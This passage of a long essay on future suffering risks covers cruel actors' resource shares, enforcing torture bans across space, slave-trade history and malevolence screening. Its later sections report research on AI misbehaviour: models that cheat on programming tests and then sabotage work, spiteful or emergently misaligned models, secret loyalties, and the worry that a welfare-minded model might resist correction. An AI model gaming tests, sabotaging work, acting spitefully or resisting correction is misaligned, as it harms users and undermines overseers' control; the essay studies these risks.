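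In the earlier model, someone with two linear aims puts his whole surplus into the stronger one, so an intermediate value of f is unlikely for any one person. If f is 10% for a group, it is therefore more likely that one holder in ten fills his galaxies with victims than that every holder sets aside a tenth of his galaxies for them.

Holders with an f near 1 would have to be unusual even among cruel people, because they would have to value suffering that nobody watches, want more of it without limit, and want nothing else as much. Some spiteful holders would not create suffering at all. For example, a man who hates utilitarians could buy galaxies and leave them empty, which would frustrate utilitarians by preventing a great deal of happiness but would not hurt anybody.

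No existing evidence gives a value for f. The respondents who said people should create hell also said what percentage of humanity they thought deserved unbearable pain forever, but the survey did not ask what they would give up to inflict it.

### Suffering that nobody wants

A majority that is benign in the sense of wishing nobody harm can still cause suffering, because causing it is profitable or because nobody notices it. Suppose the cruel hold 1% of all resources and devote all of it to torment. The majority use a tenth of their 99% to run digital workers, who suffer a tenth as much per unit of resources as the torturers' victims. In total, the workers then suffer 99% as much as the victims. If the cruel devote only a tenth of their resources to torment, the workers suffer about ten times as much as the victims.

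Suffering caused as a by-product is certainly a larger problem today than deliberate cruelty, at least for anyone who thinks that animals count. Althaus and his co-authors counted 266 million deaths from large episodes of deliberate mass killing since 1800. Factory farms kill more than 70 billion land animals a year, which exceeds that number in about a day and a half. Even if an animal's death mattered only a thousandth as much as a person's, the farms would match that toll in under four years. Deaths are a crude measure of suffering, but a better measure would have to give enormously different results to reverse the comparison.

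*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* nevertheless suggests that s-risks involving intentional harm plausibly account for most expected future suffering. Its argument, covered earlier, is that mature technology gives powerful people's values more control over what happens. This has some merit, because deliberately inflicted suffering can be far more intense than suffering caused as a side effect. A torturer looks for whatever hurts most, while an employer has no reason to cause more pain than makes workers productive. In the example, though, a tenfold difference in intensity barely offset the majority's much larger share of resources when the cruel actors devoted all of theirs to torment, and it fell far short when they devoted a tenth.

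The outcome may depend on whether useful minds have to suffer. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* considers minds that run on "gradients of bliss", so that a mistake would make them slightly less happy instead of hurting them. It leaves open whether such minds are possible and expresses doubt that our robot descendants would care enough to build them. The Center for Reducing Suffering is more pessimistic. It argues that because intense suffering seems to have helped animals survive, a competitive future might favour it too, perhaps even at the greatest possible intensity in workers designed for maximum motivation. But engineers, unlike evolution, can compare designs in advance. If a contented worker turned out to be just as productive, even slight concern for workers would be enough reason to choose that design.

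The two kinds of suffering also interact. If by-products cancel half of the good that the majority create, r doubles. With r at 99 and f at 1, the break-even share would fall from 1% to about 0.5%. Treating digital workers better would therefore help the workers and also raise the share that a cruel minority would need to outweigh the majority's good.

### Doubts about the calculation

Nobody can give a serious estimate of the probability that cruel people will hold 5% of the reachable universe. Multiplying a made-up probability by 10^22 stars gives an enormous number almost regardless of the probability, which is the problem with what decision theorists call "fanaticism". On a linear view, the break-even formula avoids some of this problem because it compares shares, so the size of the universe cancels out.

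The chance still matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 1% chance that cruel people get 5% of everything, and that otherwise they get nothing. With f at 1 and r at 99, the average loss is 5% of the value of the future, as bad as a 5% chance of human extinction. With f at 0.1% and r at 1, the loss is only 0.05%. Both sets of numbers are guesses, and the problem is a hundred times more important under the first than under the second. Discussing such scenarios might also make them more likely, by suggesting them to people who would never have thought of them.

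A deeper objection is that r may not exist. Knutsson asks whether a joule of energy could produce more units of fear or more units of pride. This is hard to answer because nobody knows what a unit of either would be, and the same may be true of pleasure and pain. One proposal is to count the smallest differences someone can notice. But a machine could then score very high by experiencing a great many of these small differences without suffering very severely, which seems to exploit the measure.

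Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure and pain share a common scale. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the view that they are opposite sides of a single dimension, which would at least put them on the same scale. Bain and Brady (2014), in *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure*, say it is open to doubt whether even the pain of a hand in freezing water and the pleasure of tasting a favourite wine are straightforward opposites, as they seem to be. If there is no common scale, there is no break-even share. A thousand worlds of torment would still be worse than one, so there would still be a reason to prevent them.

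Nearly all the large numbers also depend on the assumption that digital minds can suffer. If they can't, a cruel owner would need victims with living bodies, who require food and air, and each star would support far fewer of them. Doubt about digital minds affects r less than one might expect, because it applies to digital happiness too. If both sides fill their galaxies with digital minds that feel nothing, those minds add neither suffering nor happiness.

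Doubt about whether digital minds can feel makes a big difference only if the two sides create different kinds of minds. Suppose the majority create happy biological people, the cruel create digital victims, and there is a 10% chance that such victims can feel anything. A weight of 99 then averages out at 9.9, and the break-even share rises from 1% to about 9%. That average combines a 90% chance that the cruel are tormenting nobody with a 10% chance that suffering has its full weight and a 1% share is enough to outweigh the majority.

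## Protecting sentient beings inside distant or sovereign holdings

A ban on torture attached to the sale of a galaxy achieves nothing unless somebody can enforce it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* proposes putting such a ban in an "intergalactic constitution", a founding charter for the period after superintelligent AI arrives. The ban would cover deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Althaus and his co-authors think it could be the charter's most important provision, but they leave monitoring and enforcement to future work.

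Even if nearly everyone accepts the ban, its supporters must agree on what counts as cruelty, find out where it is happening, be able to stop it, and care enough to do so. All of this is hard on Earth, and most of it gets harder with distance.

### What the ban would cover

The United Nations Convention against Torture of 1984 defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe pain for a purpose such as punishment or getting a confession, with an official's involvement or consent. It excludes pain caused only by lawful sanctions. A private sadist on his own planet might escape this definition because no official took part. A fanatical government could write eternal torment into its criminal code and call it a lawful sanction.

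The proposed ban closes both gaps, but its wording creates others. It covers only suffering that is "deliberate" and "involuntary". The first condition leaves out digital workers who suffer only because suffering makes them productive. Under the second, an owner could evade the ban by editing his prisoners until they agreed that they deserved their pain. But if consent never counted, the ban would also apply to a monk who whips himself. Nobody knows, either, which digital minds are sentient, if any are.

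People are already arguing about a small rule of this kind. In October 2026 Business Standard reported, in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models*, that the AI company Anthropic would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. The rule applies only in extreme cases and allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In December 2026 TechSpot reported, in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, that he had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous". He says that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to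 control.

If Suleyman is right about consciousness, the rule protects nobody, but it also restricts people very little, since few need to be cruel to a chatbot. His point about control would matter even if he were wrong about consciousness, because a model that cared a lot about its own welfare might resist correction. But that is an objection to what companies teach their models, and a company can suspend an abusive user without teaching its models anything, although later training data may mention the rule.

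Anthropic can enforce its rule because customers use its models on computers that it or its partners control. It cannot stop someone who downloads another developer's model and torments it at home. The owner of a distant star system would be similarly out of reach, and could cite Suleyman to justify tormenting the beings there.

### Finding the victims

A computer the size of a planet would give off heat that astronomers could detect from far away, but the heat would be much the same whether the computer was running a prison for digital minds or a weather forecast. Inspectors would have to examine the machines themselves, and even then encryption might hide what the machines were computing. In 2009 the computer scientist Craig Gentry showed how a computer can process data without decrypting it. This is still far slower than ordinary computing, but someone with the resources of a galaxy might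 accept the slowdown.

Random inspections would work better against large prisons than small ones. Suppose inspectors thoroughly search a random 1% of the stars in a galaxy. If the owner keeps all his victims at one star, the inspectors have a 1% chance of finding them. If he uses 300 stars, they have a 95% chance of finding at least some of the victims. The worst cases would therefore be easier to detect, provided that the owner can't move or delete the victims when he sees the inspectors coming, and victims who are software would be easy to move.

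Most investigations of cruelty on Earth have relied on people who got away. Olaudah Equiano, who bought his freedom, published a book in 1789 that helped turn British opinion against the slave trade. A United Nations commission on North Korea, which the country refused to admit, heard from more than 80 witnesses in public and interviewed about 240 others in private. A digital prisoner could not escape across a border, and his owner could delete him. Forethought argues that much past progress against cruelty came from groups who protested, went on strike and persuaded others on their own behalf. Such progress might not extend to minds designed never to complain.

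### Arriving too late

Neither news of a crime nor a rescue party can travel faster than light. The table shows the shortest possible time between the first act of torture and the arrival of help, if the rescuers leave as soon as the news reaches them.

| Distance to the nearest rescuers | Shortest delay |
|---|---|
| 4 light years (the nearest star to the Sun) | 8 years |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years |
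| 2.5 million light years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 5 million years |
| 55 million light years | 110 million years |

Even an eight-year wait for rescue could be far too long, because a victim whose mind ran a million times faster than a human brain would experience it as eight million years. The expansion of space could prevent rescuers from ever reaching the most distant galaxies.

Negotiation would suffer from the same delays. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light years across. Distant galaxies would send digital copies of their representatives by radio. The copies would take 55 million years to arrive, and their decisions would take as long to return. In a trillion years the congress could hold roughly 10,000 rounds of talks, or fewer because space is expanding.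 Even a congress for the Milky Way alone would need about 100,000 years per round, so a government could rise, torture its subjects and collapse before the congress heard of it.

Rescuers who did arrive might be unable to get in. Althaus and his co-authors think the future may be heavily defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory would take far fewer resources than seizing it. If an attacker needed 100 times the defender's resources, an owner with 1% of everything could hold off the other 99% combined. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists widespread space settlement among the developments whose effects could be extremely persistent. Defence dominance is one reason, since whoever took a star system first might keep it indefinitely.

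Defence dominance means that territory is hard to capture, but destroying it might be much easier. A rescuer might decide that killing the prisoners was better than leaving them captive, but an owner who expected this could take hostages or scatter the prisons among people nobody wanted to kill.

### Why free states might leave them alone

North Korea shows how well a small, cruel state can protect itself even when it isn't light years away. It has 26 million people, nearly half of them malnourished according to the fanaticism essay, and runs prison camps where guards torture and execute inmates. A United Nations commission reported in 2014 that the camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners. It found crimes against humanity and asked the Security Council to refer the case to the International Criminal Court, but the Council never did. North Korea's economy is less than a three-thousandth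 of the world's, but it has nuclear weapons, Chinese support and artillery within range of Seoul, so an invasion could easily kill more people than it freed.

In 2005 the world's governments accepted a "responsibility to protect", agreeing to act through the Security Council if a state failed to protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity. In 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. NATO's bombing helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and years of disorder and civil war followed. Russia and China had let the resolution pass, but said afterwards that NATO had used it to change the government. They went on to veto a series of resolutions on Syria, where the war killed more than half a million people. The Libyan intervention may have saved lives in Benghazi, but it made governments less willing to authorise another.

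Weakness and fear do not explain every failure to act. Althaus and his co-authors give several reasons why free states might not want to intervene:

- Voters may prefer isolation, or may value other people's autonomy more than they want to reduce suffering in distant places.
- Intervention can look like colonialism. People who are afraid of seeming intolerant may also avoid criticising a cruel ideology if it is associated with a particular religion or culture.
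- A cruel government can be a useful ally against somebody worse.
- People who doubt that digital minds can suffer will not risk much to save them.

They also point out that people need stronger motivation to intervene when doing so takes more resources. A population that might send a few ships to free prisoners at the next star would probably not use half its resources to free them. The norm against interfering in other states is usually good because it prevents many wars, and this makes it harder to set aside when it protects a torturer.

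### Sixty years against the slave trade

Britain once accepted heavy losses to stop distant cruelty. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, and the government then spent 60 years trying to make other countries stop. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. About 5,000 British people died, mostly from disease, and the economic cost averaged 1.78% of national income a year. By comparison, rich countries spent an average of 0.23% of their national income on development aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996.

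Policing accounted for very little of the 1.78%.

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trading and supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to the West Indies and West Africa | 0.71% |
| Lost sugar shipping | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |

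Nearly all the rest of the cost came from giving up a profitable business while competitors kept theirs. That is encouraging for a ban on torture, since most people would lose nothing by it, but less so for a ban that also protected digital workers, because their owners might have to give up a business as profitable as the sugar trade was.

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade was slow even though Britain had the world's strongest navy. Slave traders avoided the patrols by sailing under other countries' flags, and ships still carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. The patrols also caused war scares with the United States and Spain, and French anger over searches of French ships forced Britain to suspend the two countries' search agreement in 1845. The trade ended when the countries that imported slaves stopped doing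 so, Brazil in 1850 and Cuba in 1867, both under British coercion. Martinez's *Slave Trade on Trial* gives much of the credit to treaties enforced by international and national courts. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues from the campaign that liberals should use force sparingly, but warns that the alternatives are unlikely to be easy either.

Britain also had advantages that a rescuer in space would lack. Slave ships had to cross open sea, where the navy could catch them, and Brazil had ports that the navy could threaten. Someone who creates victims on his own computers would not need to transport them, and a self-sufficient star system would have no trade to blockade.

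Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending Britain's patrols and found that members supported them mainly out of principled opposition to slavery, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). But Kaufmann and Pape argue that the abolitionists cared less about foreigners than about cleansing their own society of sin, and that they won partly because a major party sometimes needed their votes. They suspect that sympathy for foreigners alone is almost never enough to make a country accept such sacrifices. If so, a society might do more about a prison built by its own former citizens with its own technology than about an equally terrible one built by strangers.

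### Rules that leave with the settlers

Distance would matter much less if every probe carried a monitoring system that checked what its computers were running and stopped anything that broke the ban. The system could act without sending news home or waiting for a fleet.

Such a system might avoid decay if AI ran it. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI-run institutions could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors reinterpret the rules. An AI institution could keep many exact copies of its rules and of the minds that first understood them, and restart one of those minds to ask about cases its founders had not foreseen. The paper argues that such an institution could last if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create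 it and gave it enough power to defend itself.

Tomasik is more doubtful. He thinks it would be very hard to keep the goals of complex, constantly learning minds fixed for billions of years, so goals might diverge between galaxies that don't communicate. Both views seem partly right. It is easy to copy a rule exactly, but harder to apply it consistently to kinds of minds that didn't exist when it was written. A ban on torture should at least be easier to preserve than a complete theory of the good life.

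A more serious problem is that the monitor would have to control what the settlers build. Otherwise an owner could evade the ban by making new computers from a local asteroid and leaving the monitor out. Any group that launched in secret before the agreement would also escape it. The founders could make mistakes too. If they wrongly decided that some kind of digital mind couldn't suffer, an institution that followed their rules might ignore those minds' suffering for a million years. They could allow later amendments by radio, but then anyone who captured the transmitter or faked its signals could repeal the ban.

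Tomasik's simpler suggestion is to settle each galaxy with a mixture of factions that can monitor one another. This addresses his main doubt about sending inspectors from far away, that the locals might destroy them and nobody could prove it. Neighbours who have lived there from the start would be harder to remove, and help would be a few light years away instead of millions. But one faction could still wipe out the others, and distant galaxies might not find out or be able to intervene.

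Both ideas require an agreement before anyone leaves. Tomasik thinks this would be the easiest time to make one, because everyone would still be close enough to talk and to check what the others are launching. Inspection and intervention could then be a backup for settlements within reach, not the main protection for distant ones.

### Paying owners to stop

As an earlier section described, if treating digital workers well is cheap, people who care about them might be able to pay indifferent owners to do it, even where force can't work. Tomasik's main example is a similar bargain between two equally strong groups, one that wants to preserve wild nature and one that wants to end the suffering in it. They could fight for control of the future, each with a 50% chance of getting everything it wants. If each values that outcome at 100, fighting is worth 50 to each. Or they could agree to keep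 the large animals and the variety of species, remove most of the insects, and use some lifelike robots that feel nothing. If each side values that result at 60, both do better than by fighting.

If the migraine experiment is any guide, robots would not satisfy a sadist who knew they felt nothing. He might agree to have his memory of the bargain erased if he trusted the people erasing it. A fanatic might reject any payment as an insult. Tomasik notes that offering people money for a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, but that they are more open to exchanging one sacred value for another. So a believer who would never sell his right to punish heretics might give it up in return for a permanent guarantee that nobody will disturb his holy places.

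Britain also tried payment, giving Spain £400,000 in 1817 for a treaty that would end the Spanish slave trade by 1820. Britain could not enforce the treaty, and slave ships kept landing people in Cuba for almost half a century. Compensation to Britain's own slave owners worked much better, because Parliament could free the slaves as well as pay their owners.

Payment can also encourage the thing it is meant to stop. In the 1990s, Christian groups bought the freedom of tens of thousands of people in Sudan, many of them captives of the civil war. Journalists later reported that some sellers had passed off free villagers as slaves to collect the money. The main group involved denied this. The same could happen if a fund paid the owners of galaxies to close torture prisons. Suppose the fund pays 10 units for each prison closed, and building one takes 1 unit. If only the five cruel owners among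 1,000 have prisons, the fund pays 50 units. But the other 995 could each build a prison to earn the profit of 9 units, which would raise the total to 10,000.

A fund could avoid some of this by paying only for changes to activities that already had another purpose, such as running a factory that the owner would have built without the payment. It could also pay every owner the same amount for passing inspections, whether or not they had ever threatened anyone, but that would cost far more and require reliable inspections. Payment therefore suits suffering that is a by-product of something else, but is much less suitable when owners want the suffering or know they can exploit other people's aversion to it.

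### The danger of the enforcer

A system that could find and stop torture everywhere would have to look inside every computer, and perhaps every mind. A fanatic who captured it could use it to find nearly every heretic. Suppose that without enforcement, cruel people would hold 5% of all resources. Suppose also that a universal enforcer would stop all cruelty, but that cruel people would have a 5% chance of capturing it and controlling everything. On average, they would control 5% either way, but if they captured the enforcer, or won a war for everything, nobody outside would be left to help. By this crude measure, the enforcer would be worth having only if the chance of capture were well below 5%.

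Enforcers can also find other uses for their power without any fanatic taking over. French and American critics suspected that Britain's anti-slavery patrols were a cover for controlling the seas. Kaufmann and Pape reject this explanation because the West African bases had almost no other use at the time. But they accept that the bases may have become useful in the 1880s, when European states were dividing up Africa. The bases' founders could not have foreseen this, and their good intentions would not have prevented it.

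Majorities might also ban things that are merely strange. In 1890 the Mormon Church gave up polygamy after years of pressure from the United States government, which had moved to seize the church's property. The church's president announced a divine revelation on the subject, and Forethought notes that most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People still disagree about whether the government was protecting women or persecuting an unpopular faith. Future majorities would face much odder practices that some people will find cruel, such as merging minds, deleting one's own capacity for boredom or creating children who never grow up.

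Althaus and his co-authors propose a narrow ban on torture, and suggest in a footnote also blocking acts that other moral views, including those of fanatics, consider extremely bad, such as needlessly burning holy books, unless there are very strong reasons to allow them. This is a reasonable offer in a negotiation, and it might persuade some believers to accept the ban. But fanatics tend to object to many things, and the essay describes fundamentalists who condemn music and most books. An enforcer who had to protect everyone from whatever they hated most would have to forbid nearly everything.

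The objection is weaker against an enforcer with very limited powers. A monitor could stop a computation without reporting anything else it found, and its designers could require several rival factions to agree before anyone changed its rules. The monitor would still make mistakes, and a clever owner would find gaps in a narrow rule sooner than in a broad one. Because it could mistakenly stop a computer that somebody is living on, the monitor would need to save the minds it interrupts and let them appeal to someone nearby, rather than 55 million light years away.

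## Keeping such actors from gaining control

Stopping cruel people from gaining control of people, machines or territory would be safer than relying on a powerful enforcer, which a fanatic could take over. The best time to stop them is before anyone divides up the resources, while voters, employers and courts can still restrain the people who want power.

### Tests that a liar cannot pass

Althaus and Baumann propose developing measures of malevolence that are harder to fake than questionnaires, and using them to screen candidates for jobs such as head of government or chief executive.

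Candidates have less control over other people's ratings of them than over their own self-ratings. But a candidate may have charmed, bribed or frightened his old colleagues, and even partners judge malevolent traits badly. Ratings would probably work best on people who don't have much power yet, because raters have less reason to fear revenge.

Background checks cover what someone has done. For a top-secret security clearance, American investigators interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, and read psychiatric records. Some police forces also test officers' honesty in staged situations that the officers think are real. These methods are slow and expensive, but they could be reserved for the few jobs in which one person could do catastrophic harm.

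Physiological tests might be the hardest to fake. A brain scan could show pleasure, or a lack of distress, when someone watches another person in pain, and researchers have also studied how callous people's pupils react to upsetting pictures. But researchers have to develop such tests using known cases, who are mostly prisoners and patients, and Althaus and Baumann point out that the most dangerous people have good self-control and never get a diagnosis. A surgeon might also look calm at the sight of blood for innocent reasons. No physiological test is ready for this use, and measures that are harder to fake tend to be less precise.

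### What a 90% accurate test would do

Suppose 10,000 people apply for powerful jobs and 2% are dangerous. Suppose also that a test correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous people and 90% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 200 dangerous people | 180 | 20 |
| 9,800 harmless people | 980 | 8,820 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 people flagged, or about 16%, are dangerous, so a flag is far from proof that someone is dangerous. But only 20 of the 8,840 people cleared are dangerous, so choosing from that group reduces the risk of picking someone dangerous from 2% to about 0.2%. That could be very useful to an employer with many good applicants. Screening is much harder to use in an election between two candidates, where a single false alarm could decide who governs.

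A second test of the people flagged would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. It would flag 162 dangerous people and 98 harmless ones, so 62% of those who failed both tests would be dangerous. But the number of dangerous people who got through would rise from 20 to 38. If dangerous people could use the same charm to pass either test, the second would add little.

Dangerous people who fail one employer's screening can also apply elsewhere. Someone with a 10% chance of passing each time has a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven applications, if the results are independent. Employers could prevent this by sharing results, but then one false alarm could end a harmless person's career.

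The test works much worse for finding rare, extreme cases. If one person in a million is extremely cruel, testing 10 million people would flag nine of the ten who are, along with about a million others. The test might also miss fanatics who take no pleasure in cruelty. A fanatic's past statements and writings may be better evidence, as with Hitler, who published his plans eight years before he took power.

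### Misuse and unfairness

Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them to hospitals. Even a test given in good faith can look politically motivated. Indonesia requires presidential candidates to pass a medical examination that covers mental and physical health. In 2004, Indonesia excluded Abdurrahman Wahid, a former president who was nearly blind, and his supporters called the rule discriminatory.

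Testing may also be unfair even when nobody abuses it. People don't choose their temperament, and someone with little natural sympathy may have behaved decently all his life. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers already select for traits people can't choose, such as intelligence. That is true, but failing an intelligence test doesn't mark someone as evil. *What is malevolence?* stresses that malevolence is a matter of degree, so any pass mark would also be somewhat arbitrary.

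These objections are weaker against screening for a few unusual roles than against testing everyone. If engineers someday copy a human brain onto a computer, the first person they copy might have millions of duplicates. Rejecting a harmless volunteer would do little damage, but accepting a sadist could be a disaster. Althaus and Baumann make a similar case for screening people whose judgments guide the training of powerful AI.

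### Limits on whoever gets the job

Some dangerous people will pass any test, so what they can do in office also matters. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that much of political science is already about this, and that elections, the separation of powers and other checks may be the most promising measures. They also mention choosing leaders by lottery, which would help only if elections favour ruthless people.

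Many newer proposals are meant to stop a small group from seizing power with obedient AI instead of soldiers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* summarises recommendations from researchers at Forethought: AI systems should refuse to help with coups, outsiders should check them for secret loyalties, and no small group should have exclusive access to the most capable ones. The essay also recommends better protection against theft and limits on fanatical regimes' access to computing power.

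| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Elections, courts and legislatures that can remove a leader | Long established in democracies |
| Screening of leaders for malevolence | A proposal, with no reliable test |
| Limits on chip exports | The United States has restricted exports to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times |
| AI that refuses to help with coups | Written policy for Anthropic's Claude models |
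| Checks for secret loyalties | A proposal, which no US federal law requires |
| A charter for space that bans extreme suffering | A proposal |

In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants its models to refuse to help anybody, including Anthropic itself, seize power illegitimately. This is a good rule, but the people best placed to organise such a coup could train a version of the model without it. Outside checks would therefore matter more than a company's own promise. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess large-scale risks. The accompanying code of practice names four such risks, including cyber-attacks and loss of human control, but not coups.

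Some of these measures could work against each other. Export controls that keep advanced chips out of autocracies give fanatics less to seize, but they may also worsen relations between great powers. By the fanaticism essay's crude count, more than 70% of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during or as a direct result of great-power conflicts. A war over chips could produce the kind of regime the export controls were meant to weaken.

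### How training could produce spite

An AI system might want to harm others even if nobody asked it to. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines a spiteful AI as one that, at least in some circumstances, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself, and describes four ways training might produce one.

Competition is the most direct way for training to reward an AI system for harming others. Suppose a system can either lose to its rival 10 to 12, or give up one point to destroy five of the rival's and win 9 to 7. Developers will reward the destruction if they keep whichever system scores higher, but discourage it if they reward each system only for its own score.

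Spite can also pay by making a system's threats more believable, and a system may learn it by imitating vengeful people.

Finally, systems may apply what they learned in training to situations that training didn't cover. For example, systems might cooperate throughout training because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If no betrayal occurs, the punishment never happens and training never corrects its severity. The first betrayal might then lead to a punishment far worse than anyone intended.

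To address these causes, developers could reward absolute scores, replace zero-sum contests, filter out examples of pointless revenge, and search for situations that provoke spite so they can penalise it. They would still want systems to resist exploitation, and it is hard to tell spite from reasonable punishment. A system known to be less spiteful might also get worse deals from ruthless rivals, although the Center expects this effect to be small. The Center is not confident that any of these measures would work on a system whose developers had otherwise lost control of its aims, because nobody knows how far motives formed early in training survive.

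There is still little evidence on competitive training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), language models trained by reward in games with other models became opportunistic and learned to exploit even advanced commercial systems. A modified method, which accounts for how each player's actions affect what the others learn, trained them to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. But opportunism is closer to greed than to spite. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the group had tested whether training on games with a fixed total to divide makes models spiteful in general, but had not yet published the results.

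### Narrow lessons and broad malice

There is much more evidence about training that changes a model's behavior beyond the task taught. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. Afterwards it sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked about unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

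One explanation is that a language model learns many characters, or personas, from the text it first trains on. Code that would secretly endanger its user is evidence of a bad character, so the model shifts towards that character in everything it does. To test this, Nadaf had a model process the same text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and recorded the pattern of differences in its internal activity. Training that normally produced 27.7% misaligned answers produced none when Nadaf blocked this pattern throughout. Adding the pattern to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

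That is strong evidence for the persona explanation in one moderate-sized model, but blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf did not reproduce the original contrast in the same model's free answers, where the security-course version did slightly worse than the plain insecure code. The pattern also separates recklessness from caution, and a reckless adviser doesn't necessarily want anyone to suffer.

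The headline rates in this research have the same problem, because a single figure can combine bad advice, lies and a wish to dominate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a larger model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and that steering its internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that two models with the same rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways, and measures eight kinds of behaviour separately. For the risk of deliberate cruelty, the most relevant number would be how often a model tries to make someone suffer when it gains nothing from doing so.

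The effect can also arise from ordinary training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models learned to cheat on real programming tasks, then also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious people. In a later reproduction, openly available models consistently learned to cheat but developed the broader misbehaviour less reliably.

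Three remedies worked in Anthropic's experiment: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which the Center on Long-Term Risk helped develop. In inoculation prompting, developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training. The model then learns to associate cheating with being asked to cheat, so it is less likely to cheat in general.

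The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* now focuses on how sadistic, spiteful and punitive personas arise, on the grounds that an AI beyond human control would do less harm if it were indifferent than if it were malicious. This approach may stop working if models become less like personas as developers do more post-training, a possibility that Anthropic's *persona selection model* raises.

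A cruel person can use a model that has no malice of its own. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for causes such as violent extremism. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. Newer models have since replaced these, but the gap shows that whether a model complies depends heavily on what its developer chooses to prevent.

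### Making fanaticism less attractive

Althaus and his co-authors also want to reduce political polarization, because extremists on each side use the other's behaviour to justify their own. In Germany, Communists and Nazis together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 56% in 1933. One proposed remedy is proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, because parties that need coalition partners have less reason to call other parties evil.

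Weimar Germany complicates the case for proportional representation, because it already had that system, which let the Nazis into parliament in 1928 with less than 3% of the vote. But the 37% they won in July 1932 might have given them an outright majority under Britain's first-past-the-post system. Voting systems probably matter less than whether other parties will work with extremists. In January 1933 conservatives made Hitler chancellor in a cabinet with only two other Nazis, expecting to control him, and within two months he could make laws without parliament.

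### Whether fanatics should have a vote

People may eventually have to decide together what to do with the resources beyond Earth. Giving everyone a say is fair, and people with different views can catch one another's mistakes. Althaus and his co-authors doubt that this argument applies to fanatics, who don't want to learn from the discussion. But they point out that people can take part without having unlimited influence. For example, if ten of 100 delegates were fanatics who wanted to torture heretics, they could join the discussion without being able to decide the outcome alone.

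| How the delegates decide | What the ten fanatics can do |
|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | Block every decision |
| A simple majority decides everything | Choose the winner if the others split 46 to 44, and demand concessions in return |
| Each delegate controls 1% of the territory | Do as they like in 10% of it |
| A majority decides, but cannot permit torture | Speak, vote and bargain over everything else |

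The last rule is the best of these, and Germany has something like it. Its constitution forbids any amendment that would abandon human dignity or democracy, and its highest court can ban parties that try to destroy the democratic order. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communists in 1956. In 2017 it declined to ban another far-right party, which it found hostile to the constitution but too weak to be a threat.

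Critics can fairly call such limits intolerant, and excluding people completely can start the conflict it is meant to prevent. In 1992 the Algerian army cancelled an election that an Islamist party was about to win, and the civil war that followed killed perhaps 100,000 people or more. The army had some reason for its fear, since some of the party's leaders had openly rejected democracy, but nobody knows whether their rule would have been as bad as the war. If the essay's estimate is right, excluding all fanatics would mean excluding 6–12% of humanity. People who expect to get nothing have a reason to fight even when they will probably lose. If they instead had a secure 10% of the territory, and valued territory in proportion to its size, they would need a better than 10% chance of winning everything to justify risking their share.

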